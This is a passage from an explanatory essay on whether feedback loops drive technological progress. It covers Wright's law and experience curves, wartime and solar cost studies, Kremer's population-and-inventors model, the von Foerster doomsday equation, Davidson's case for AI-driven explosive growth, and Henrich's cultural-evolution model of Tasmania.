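Falling prices can also cause production to grow. Lafond and colleagues explain this with a model by William Nordhaus. Suppose that production experience does not lower costs, and that costs fall 5 percent a year because of better materials from other industries. Growing incomes raise demand by 10 percent a year, and each 1 percent fall in price raises it by another 1 percent. Production then grows about 15 percent a year. Because costs fall a third as fast as production rises, they fall about 21 percent each time cumulative production doubles.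 This is almost exactly Wright's figure, even though experience played no part in lowering costs.

Forecasting tests haven't settled whether growing production causes costs to fall. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and tested how well six proposed laws predicted later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, did best. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that its lead over an exponential time trend is small, and that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This would be expected if production in most of these industries grew roughly exponentially.

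### How strongly buyers must respond

Suppose for now that Wright's law is causal. Whether the loop then accelerates depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If the price equals the cost and demand is proportional to price^(−e), yearly production is proportional to Z^(e × w). With suitable units,

dZ/dt = Z^(e × w)

so the feedback exponent for cumulative production is e × w. Growth is exponential if this equals 1, which requires an elasticity of 1/w:

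| Fall in cost per doubling | w | Elasticity needed for exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

An elasticity of 3.1 means that halving the price multiplies sales by more than eight. Sales of some products may respond this strongly for a while, as when solar power first became cheaper than coal in sunny countries, but this can hardly last once most potential buyers have bought. Quiggin estimates an elasticity slightly above 1 for computing, which would require costs to fall by nearly half with each doubling of production.

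With an elasticity of 2 and Wright's 20 percent, the loop is well short of the threshold, and the percentage growth of production would keep slowing. Kurzweil's measure is closer to what a dollar buys, for which the feedback exponent is 1 + e − 1/w. This exponent also equals 1 at the threshold. With an elasticity of 2 it is about −0.1, so even the absolute yearly gain in what a dollar buys would shrink slightly.

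A weaker loop can still amplify growth that comes from elsewhere. Suppose rising incomes increase demand by 5 percent a year. If buyers ignore prices, costs fall by 1.6 percent a year at Wright's 20 percent learning rate. They fall by 2.4 percent a year if the price elasticity of demand is 1, and by 4.5 percent if it is 2. These elasticities make progress faster, but they don't make it accelerate.

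Dividing the growth of production by the fall in prices does not give a valid estimate of the elasticity. If production grows exponentially and costs follow Wright's law, this ratio is always 1/w, regardless of how buyers would have responded to other prices. Every such industry would therefore seem to have a loop exactly strong enough to sustain itself.

### American production in the Second World War

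Researchers can separate the effects of experience and time on costs only if production changes for reasons other than cost. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and commanders' needs at the front determined most orders. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output also rose, levelled off and then fell, which broke its usual correlation with time.

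Lafond and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. So the savings didn't depend on a high rate of output, but they could have come from either accumulated experience or the passage of time, and it isn't possible to separate those two using a single product.

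Lafond and colleagues therefore combined many products in three sets of data, and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The last column here converts their estimates for experience into the elasticity that a self-sustaining loop would need:

| Data | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% | 4.6 |
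| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% | 18 |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% | 9.4 |

They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally, and kept this conclusion in the 2022 published version. When they left time out of the estimate for labour hours, they got Wright's 20 percent. So a simple experience curve overstates how much experience lowers costs, but experience still lowers them. This result is much better evidence for feedback than any trend line. It also makes the loop look too weak to sustain exponential growth, since few products have an elasticity of 5, let alone 18.

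The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. Nobody recorded how many units of each product firms had made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues had to make assumptions. For each aircraft model, for example, they assumed that earlier production equaled 20 percent of wartime output. They report that the share due to time can't exceed about 70 percent unless the assumptions about earlier production are implausible. But the effect of experience on contract prices vanishes if the analysis gives each branch its own time trend.

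Government negotiators also used Wright's law to predict costs when they bargained with aircraft makers. Contract prices may therefore have followed the law partly because both sides expected them to, much as chipmakers followed their roadmaps. But the government renegotiated contracts after the work was done to limit profits, which gave firms less reason to cut costs than in a commercial market.

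The part of the cost decline attributed to time is also hard to interpret, because it includes anything that lowered costs at the same rate for all products. That could include know-how that spread between factories because of the war, in which case part of the "time" effect would be an effect of demand. Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war production to their estimates, but found no consistent effect.

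### Investment and quality in the Liberty shipyards

Researchers can also attribute gains to experience that came from other changes made at the same time. The Liberty ship was a standard welded cargo ship, and according to Thompson (1999), 16 American yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years, the largest production run of any class of ship. Labour hours per ship fell steeply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed most of this fall to learning, and the Liberty yards became a standard example of learning by doing, which means improving by repeating routine work.

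The economist Peter Thompson used records from the National Archives to add data on the yards' investment in equipment. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), he found that the estimated rate of learning depended heavily on whether he included this investment. Yards with more equipment need fewer hours per ship even if nobody learns anything. Lafond and colleagues read his results as showing that most of the gain in labour productivity came from the investment.

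Quality also fell. In a 1997 working paper, Thompson examined Calship, one of the largest yards, and measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures that threatened the crew's lives. As output per worker rose at Calship, so did the amount of equipment and the risk of these fractures. Hours saved by building worse ships aren't progress, but on an experience curve they look the same as hours saved by better methods.

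The investment in equipment is harder to classify. Large orders prompted the yards to install it, so higher demand led to fewer hours per ship, as the loop requires. But a yard that bought the same equipment at the start could have had much of the benefit before launching any ships. In that case, cumulative production would have predicted the savings without causing them. The equipment also cost money, so the total cost of a ship must have fallen by less than the labour hours did.

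Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data and found that the shipbuilders forgot what they had learned far more slowly than other researchers had reported, and possibly not at all. This favours the loop, because if rapid forgetting were common, a pause in production would undo earlier gains.

### Research, factories and practice in solar panels

Solar panels have followed Wright's law since the 1970s, with costs falling about 20 percent for each doubling of cumulative production. To find out why, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied how manufacturers make panels instead of comparing costs with output. They wrote an equation that splits the cost per watt into silicon, other materials and the costs of running a factory, then calculated how much each contributed to the fall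 from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

Dividing up the savings takes some care because the improvements multiply. If a panel costs $4 per watt, doubling its efficiency saves $2. Halving its manufacturing cost afterwards saves only $1 more, but in the opposite order the manufacturing improvement would save the $2. The method that Kavlak and colleagues use would give each $1.50, in proportion to the logarithms of the changes. These were some of the largest contributions:

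| | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 23% |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16% |
| Silicon wafer thickness in micrometres | 500 | 180 | 14%, with less waste |
| Area of a wafer in square centimetres | 90 | 243 | 11% |
| Yearly output of a typical factory in megawatts | 1 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Share of production free of faults | 75% | 95% | 7% |

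Cheaper materials other than silicon contributed another 21 percent. Kavlak and colleagues also broke down the fall in cost by the kind of activity that caused it. They attributed 59 percent to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale and only 7 percent to learning by doing. So Wright's law described the cost of solar panels well even though learning by doing, the most obvious explanation for the law, contributed little to the fall.

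The loop may still have worked because sales pay for companies' research and larger factories. On that basis, Kavlak and colleagues estimated that policies to increase demand, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, caused roughly 60 percent of the fall in cost. This figure assumes that private companies produced half of the gains from research. If they had produced none, the share would be closer to a third. Kavlak and colleagues also estimated that up to 23 percent of the fall came from developments outside the solar industry, such as cheap silicon rejected by chipmakers. Solar sales could not have caused these developments.

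These shares partly reflect the researchers' judgement. They counted the rise in fault-free production as learning and the thinner wafers as research, though factory experience may have helped with both. The shares also depend on the form of the cost equation. For 1980 to 2001, Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 percent of the savings to larger factories, whereas an earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46 percent to them. Nemet's figure is higher because he assumed that factory size affects all costs, including materials, which Kavlak and colleagues excluded.

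The shares also depend on whether one measures savings in dollars or percentages. About $25 of the $28 saved per watt came before 2001, when panels were expensive, so the overall figures mostly describe that period. But costs fell by a factor of 7 before 2001 and by a factor of nearly 4 afterwards. Weighting the two periods by these percentage changes almost doubles the share due to larger factories, to about a fifth. Percentages are better for studying acceleration, as they were for transistor counts.

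Estimates of China's role also depend on whether the fall in costs is measured in dollars or as a ratio. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, attribute 0.05 percent of the fall in solar costs since 1957 to China. They estimate that solar electricity became 1,000 times cheaper before Chinese panels reached world markets and ten times cheaper afterwards, and that China accounts for about half of the later reduction. The 0.05 percent is a share of the dollar decline, almost all of which came before Chinese panels reached world markets. Measured as a ratio, the whole fall consists of four tenfold reductions, and China's half of the last one is about an eighth of the total.

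Solar panel costs fell somewhat faster over time, by 8.9 percent a year from 1980 to 2001 and 11.4 percent a year from 2001 to 2012. Typical factories grew 13-fold in the first period and 75-fold in the second, which was about half as long. The share of the savings that came from larger factories rose from 8 to 36 percent. This fits the idea that a larger market sped up progress through larger factories. But the comparison uses data from only three years (1980, 2001 and 2012), and silicon prices rose sharply and fell again within the second period.

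The solar researcher Martin Green raises a different objection in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019). He argues that Kavlak and colleagues overlook chance interactions of people and events, without which solar panels would probably still be expensive. He may be right about the history, since the savings from thinner wafers don't explain why a particular firm set out to make them. But such chance events don't by themselves explain why costs fell so regularly for four decades.

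### Why costs follow a power law

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues derive this regularity, known as Wright's law, from a model in which engineers try changes at random and keep those that save money.

Consider a part whose possible replacements are equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the part now costs c, a random replacement is cheaper with probability c. When it is cheaper, it saves c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is the product of the two, so

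dc/dt = −c²/2

where t is the number of attempts. In the long run, cost is proportional to 1/t and halves whenever the number of attempts doubles. Each success reduces the cost by the same percentage on average, but successes become rarer as the part gets cheaper.

Parts usually depend on one another. A new motor may need a new gearbox and a new mounting, for example. In the model, a change to one part forces new random costs on a group of d linked parts, and the engineers accept the change only if the total for the group falls. When the group's total cost is half as high, the chance of success is half as high for a single part, a quarter as high for two parts and an eighth for three. Cost then falls in proportion to t^(−1/d):

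| Linked parts | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 10 | 7% |

Three linked parts give almost exactly Wright's figure. The long-run rate depends on how many parts must change together, but not on the total number of parts. The full formula for the exponent is 1/(γ × d), where d is the number of parts that must change together and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In this example, γ equals 1.

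If attempts increase in proportion to production and γ is 1, exponential growth requires an elasticity of d. That means an elasticity of 3 for a product with three linked parts and 10 for one with ten. Simple designs should therefore have much stronger feedback loops than complicated ones.

The parts of a real design differ in how many links they have to other parts. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The part that improves slowest limits the whole technology. If there is only one such part, costs stay nearly flat for long periods and then drop suddenly, but if several parts are equally slow, their separate drops average out to a smooth curve. This may be why solar costs fell steadily, since Kavlak and colleagues found that the savings came from many sources of similar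 size.

The model gives a reason for the shape of the curve, but the engineers in it learn nothing from earlier successes. With constant effort and γ at 1, the feedback exponent for what a dollar buys is 1 − d, which is never above 0, whereas the rough estimate for chip density was 0.8. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real designers should do better than random search, because they know some science and remember what worked before.

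They also suggest a test. Engineers already chart which parts of a design affect which others, so researchers could count these links for many technologies and check whether costs fell faster for designs with fewer links. This would measure the suspected cause separately from the cost trend. However, nobody has an independent measure of γ, and researchers would still have to decide what represents the number of attempts, which could be production, research spending or time. The model therefore fits Wright's law without showing that production is the cause.

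### Solar and wind power up to 2026

Wind power shows that large-scale production doesn't always make things cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer assembled about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs in more than 60 countries. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the remaining costs of a solar plant, such as installation and permits, have each fallen by about 12 percent a year. The cost of wind turbines fell by about 4 percent a year, but the remaining costs of a wind farm haven't fallen in almost three decades, even though firms have installed far more turbines.

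Baumgärtner and Farmer think the reason is that turbines kept getting bigger. Larger turbines generate cheaper electricity but are harder to install, which may have offset what the installers learned. Solar panels stayed about the same size, so crews could repeat and standardize the work. Wright measured the cost of a fixed design, but the task of installing turbines changed as they grew. A forecaster who applied one learning rate to the whole wind farm would expect costs to fall too far.

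They also found that unusually high or low installation costs in a country move back towards the world average over about five to seven years. A plausible explanation is that firms learn from projects abroad. If so, a country can benefit from other countries' experience, and a test that uses only its own production would underestimate the effect of experience on costs.

Steady exponential growth has so far prevented a test of whether costs fall with time or with cumulative production, but solar and wind may eventually provide one. At current growth rates, they would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs depend on time alone. If costs depend on cumulative production, they expect $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for replacing fossil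 fuels. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, so it may take many years to tell which explanation is right, even if growth slows markedly.

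## World population growth and the number of inventors

Population size may drive an older feedback loop than the one involving buyers of solar panels. More people have more ideas, which improve technology. Better technology feeds more people, who then have still more ideas. On this account, progress sped up for thousands of years because the number of inventors kept growing, whatever tools they had.

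### How more people could speed up progress

The best-known version of this account is a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers adopt it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer also assumes that each invention improves technology by a percentage, so that

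(dA/dt)/A = g × p

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population and g is the research productivity of one person.

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that the food supply limits population. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × p^α

where α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A × p^(α−1). Kremer puts 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, at about a third. Doubling the population without better technology then cuts income per person by 21 percent.

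Malthus assumed that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income keeps returning to that level. If technology improves by 1 percent, population can grow by about 3 percent before income is back where it started. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Substituting the first equation gives

dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)] × p²

The feedback exponent is 2, so growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

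The model doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer or more advanced than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from all over the world. So the loop can be tested only on the whole world, or on places that had no contact with each other.

### Growth rates since the Stone Age

Kremer's first test used estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990, divided into 37 periods. If the model is right, the growth rate in each period should be proportional to the population at its start. If population doesn't affect technology, the two should be unrelated.

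He found that each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth per year (0.524, with a standard error of 0.026). The fitted line passed close to zero, as the model requires, and population explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the slope hardly changed but the share explained fell to 62 percent. Combining his periods into longer ones shows how well the line fits at different times:

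| Period | People at start (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% | 0.47% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.90% | 1.58% |

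The theory that a larger population has more inventors and therefore grows faster fits the data well from 1500 onwards but poorly before that. Population grew nearly three times as fast in the last millennium BC as in the first millennium AD, when there were far more people to have ideas.

Population growth rates rose faster and faster, so many variables that rise over time would not have fitted the data. The calendar year, for instance, explains almost nothing. But Kremer reports that a variable that grows exponentially over time can displace population from the equation altogether. A growth rate that rises exponentially produces Kurzweil's double exponential, so this test can't distinguish Kremer's causal explanation from Kurzweil's curve. Kremer replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over the whole period.

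### Lands cut off by the sea

His other test is closer to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted and the rising sea flooded land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If each region began with similar technology and a population proportional to its area, the larger regions should have progressed faster.

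By 1500, the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of Australia. Tasmanians came fourth. They lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost some techniques they once had. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in this order only one time in 24, or one in 120 if Flinders Island counts as a fifth.

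He also calculated how dense each population should have become, after choosing the strength of the feedback to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania stayed almost as sparsely populated as they began, but its figure for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. It also requires each additional billion people to raise growth by 3.35 percentage points, more than six times the effect in the first test. Kremer suggests that the population in 10,000 BC may have been larger than he assumed, which would reduce the discrepancy.

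Unlike Kurzweil's evidence, this test measures the suspected cause, land area, independently of the outcome. But besides more inventors, a larger landmass has more climates, more ores and more species of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and the Old World had most of the large animals suited to farming. Four or five regions are too few to separate these advantages from the effect of population.

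### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Kremer's first test followed a much stranger paper. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they had no economic model. They reasoned that animals in a crowded environment compete with each other, whereas people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole plays a single game against nature. More people might then make each person more productive instead of less. Their fitted formula was

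N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. The implied feedback exponent is 2.01, almost exactly the 2 of Kremer's model.

Under the formula, population becomes infinite late in 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the date a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had always kept up, but would be "squeezed to death".

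For three decades the formula did well. The population figures up to 1990 here are Kremer's, and the later ones are United Nations estimates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

World population was slightly above the formula's prediction at first, and in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to fail around 1993. It predicted about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. In July, Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* put the actual number at roughly 8.3 billion, citing the UN.

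Even a good fit to the population data leaves the date at which the curve reaches infinity uncertain. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with slightly weaker feedback, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

The paper was more careful than its title suggests. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on births to keep the population steady, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday and was pointing to limits of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Most parents made this change without the heavy taxes on large families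 that the paper mentions as a possible measure.

### Why more output stopped producing more people

In Malthus's model, extra output led to population growth. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Kremer's linear relationship between population and its growth rate implies that a population of 8.3 billion would grow by more than 4 percent a year, but actual growth has averaged 1.2 percent since 1990 and is now below 1 percent.

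Kremer's fuller model includes a reason for this. Population growth is limited because people can have only so many children, but technological progress has no such limit in the model. It eventually exceeds what population growth can absorb, and income per person rises. With land's share at one-third, a population growing by 2 percent a year can absorb technological progress of only about 0.7 percent a year, and anything beyond that makes people richer. Richer families have more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at higher incomes. Economists have proposed several reasons for the decline, including longer education and the higher wages that women give up when they stay at home. In the model, rising incomes therefore eventually slow population growth, which weakens the loop between population and technology.

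Rising income may not be the whole explanation. The Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (红星新闻, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who find that births are also falling in poorer countries and among less educated people. They estimate that world fertility may drop below replacement level, at which each generation just replaces the last, in 2026. By their estimates, population would peak at 9 billion in 2056, compared with 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s in the UN forecast that Rhein-Zeitung cites.

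### Whether the break confirms the cause

A real test is whether technology stopped accelerating once extra output no longer produced extra people. Slower population growth proves little by itself, since fewer births would cause it whatever drives technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that technology did stop accelerating. He dates the fall in family size to around 1880 in the leading economies. Their income per person has grown by a steady 2 percent or so a year since 1900.

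This fits the loop, but it contradicts Kremer's simplest equation, in which technology improves at a rate proportional to population. There are about five times as many people as in 1900, so by this equation progress should be about five times as fast, even with smaller families. Because ideas cross borders, the population of the whole world should matter, and its growth kept speeding up until the 1960s. A test result that dates the break to 1880 therefore requires an explanation of why births in a few rich countries counted for so much more than births elsewhere.

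Kremer therefore also considers a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones. Adapted to the notation used earlier for feedback, it is

dA/dt = g × p^m × A^a

where m measures how strongly extra people speed up research and a is the feedback exponent of technology by itself. The simple model sets both to 1. If a is below 1, as it seems to be for computer chips, a growing population can produce steady progress instead of accelerating progress.

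This equation can also be used to compare population growth with technology itself as the cause of the historical acceleration. Kremer shows that if technology had sped up its own growth without a growing population, which is close to Kurzweil's first loop, the exponent a would have to be about 4 to reproduce the past. Each doubling of technology would then make it grow eight times as fast. He estimates that technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not then accelerate anywhere near eightfold. More generally, any a above 1 implies that growth keeps speeding up, whatever happens to the birth rate.

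Kremer thinks it unlikely that the exponent was 4 for most of history and then fell, because research has become more systematic and one discovery should now lead to the next more readily. His argument isn't decisive, since the easier discoveries may have run out. But the exponent would have had to fall at about the time that families got smaller, which would be a coincidence.

Kremer combines ancient and modern growth rates to get illustrative values of 1.2 for m and 0.4 for a. While population still followed technology, it rose as the cube of A, so the exponent for the whole feedback loop was 3 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 4. Without the population response, the exponent is only 0.4, so on these numbers population supplied nine-tenths of the feedback. The calculation assumes that the same equation holds before and after the break, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

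The break is better evidence for Kremer's cause than the long curve before it, because acceleration stopped after a condition changed, which is the kind of observation Popper asked for. But this happened only once, while education, industry and research were also changing. Kremer also built falling births into his model after births had begun to fall, so he explained the break but did not predict it.

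### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Another objection is that the acceleration before 1800 may not have been as smooth as the loop requires. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, Kremer's fitted slope gives 5 million in 1000 BC, when there were actually about 50 million. Starting from 170 million in AD 1, the same slope gives an infinite population in the twelfth century. Plagues and wars can explain why growth after AD 1 fell short of the curve, but they can hardly explain why population grew more than tenfold between 10,000 and 1000 BC instead of by a quarter. The obvious explanation for that faster growth is the spread of farming.

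In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to show steady acceleration, and that history may instead consist of a few distinct changes in growth, above all the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson (2000) had already described world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. Such a history looks like acceleration over the long run, but explaining it requires a cause for each jump rather than steady growth in the number of inventors. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dated the start of the latest phase to around 1700.

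Kremer looked for breaks of this kind. When he weighted his data by the length of the periods, he found no clear sign of one. Without the weights, he found some evidence of a break around 200 BC, and of another in 1800 if he ended the data in 1960. He prefers the continuous account because it is simpler. But a smooth loop and separate jumps can occur together if some inventions, such as farming, open the way to many others.

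The population data may be too uncertain to settle this. Figures for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and experts disagree widely about them. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people, and another series he tried gives 86.5 million. He points out that random errors should hide the relationship rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population at some date, low population will appear to precede fast growth, the opposite of what the model predicts. But this argument doesn't cover errors that run in the same direction for centuries.

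Estimates of world output add less independent evidence than they seem to. DeLong (1998) took his population figures from Kremer, and his income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates began only in 1820. According to Hanson, who used DeLong's series, DeLong estimated earlier incomes from a relation between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950. DeLong's ancient output figures are therefore largely derived from population figures. Maddison's later estimates also draw heavily on Kremer's main source for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

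David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to such a series in 2020. In his model, a plague shifts the whole later path of the population instead of causing only a temporary departure, as it would in an ordinary fitted curve. This is more realistic when growth depends on the level already reached. Davidson reports that the model fits the data well back to 10,000 BC and predicts infinite output in about 2047.

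Recent growth doesn't follow that path. On a curve of this type, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Davidson notes that world output first grew by more than 0.3 percent a year in 1400, when 647 years were left. The curve then gives 1.3 percent for 1900 and about 9 percent for 2026. Actual growth passed 3 percent shortly after 1900, when it was well above the curve, and is still around 3 percent, which is now far below it. A century without acceleration looks more like a change in the process itself than the effect of a shock, which could explain a bad decade.

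### Machines in place of extra people

Davidson argues that if the loop broke because higher output no longer led to more people, something else that output can buy might restore it. For most of history, he writes, labour, equipment and technology were all accumulable, meaning that higher output increased the stock of each. Together they had increasing returns, so doubling all three more than doubled output, and growth sped up. After families got smaller, only equipment and technology still grew with output, and these weren't enough to keep growth accelerating.

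AI systems that could do people's work, including research, would be both labour and equipment. More output would pay for more of these systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concludes that growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year is plausible this century but far from certain.

With Kremer's illustrative values of 1.2 for m and 0.4 for a, the new loop makes growth self-sustaining if each 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by at least 0.5 percent. Suppose society spends a constant share of its output on AI researchers, and output rises in proportion to technology. Each 1 percent improvement then raises effort by 1 percent, the exponents add up to 1.6, and growth is hyperbolic. But if extra researchers largely duplicate each other's work, so that m is only 0.5, the exponents add up to 0.9 and percentage growth slows down. The argument therefore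 depends on what the machines can do and on numbers that nobody has measured well.

Davidson discusses the objections that no part of the economy has shown explosive growth so far, and that a few tasks only people can do might become the bottleneck, however many machines do the rest. The experts in the most comprehensive survey he found also disagree with him. They all thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. Davidson replies that the experts were reminded of twentieth-century growth but not of the acceleration over the previous 10,000 years, and that they weren't asked about unlikely outcomes.

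The fuller text published by Open Philanthropy adds that steady exponential growth is hard to explain. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or dies away. Davidson thinks the best explanation for the past century is that the number of researchers grew exponentially while ideas got harder to find. The number of researchers can't keep growing this way once population peaks, unless an ever larger share of people become researchers. So the same theory predicts that progress will slow down this century without machines that can replace researchers.

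## Group size and the growth of shared techniques

Kremer models progress as depending on the number of inventors and assumes that nobody forgets an invention. But a technique lasts only as long as people keep learning it from one another. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. If larger groups are better at both improving and keeping techniques, growing populations could have sped up progress in both ways. Researchers can test this idea in the laboratory, where they control group size.

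### Copying the best, with errors

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a group of N people learning a skill such as making fishing nets. Everyone tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than the net-maker they copy because they misunderstand or forget parts of the method, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the best of these few.

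A typical learner falls short of the best net-maker by an amount α, which is large if the skill is hard to learn. The learners' results also vary, and β measures how widely. The group's average skill, z, then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape Henrich assumes for the spread of results. The −α is the loss from imperfect copying. The rest is the gain from having N people to choose from. The best person stands out more in a larger group, but each doubling of the group adds only 0.69 × β. Varied mistakes help, because they give the next generation more to choose from.

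Setting Δz to zero gives the smallest group that can maintain the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

In a smaller group, average skill declines even though everyone copies the best person available. With β at 1, the formulas give these values:

| Difficulty (α) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
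| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

Simulations in the textbook chapter *Demography* come close to these thresholds, with 639 learners for a difficulty of 7 and 4,806 for a difficulty of 9. If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps getting better at the easier skills but starts to lose the skill with a difficulty of 8.

### Tasmania after the sea rose

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after the rising sea cut it off, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. People had walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. At the time of European contact, about 4,000 people lived on the island, with a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these, plus hundreds of specialized tools. Henrich estimates that a typical skill had about 800 learners, after excluding children,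 older people and whichever sex didn't practise it.

He argues that isolation left the Tasmanians with too few learners for their harder skills. Their stone tools, which are easier to copy, improved slightly, but their bone tools became rarer. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. The Tasmanians may have lost warm clothing too, because they probably used some of the bone tools to make it. Fish bones disappear from the record around the same time.

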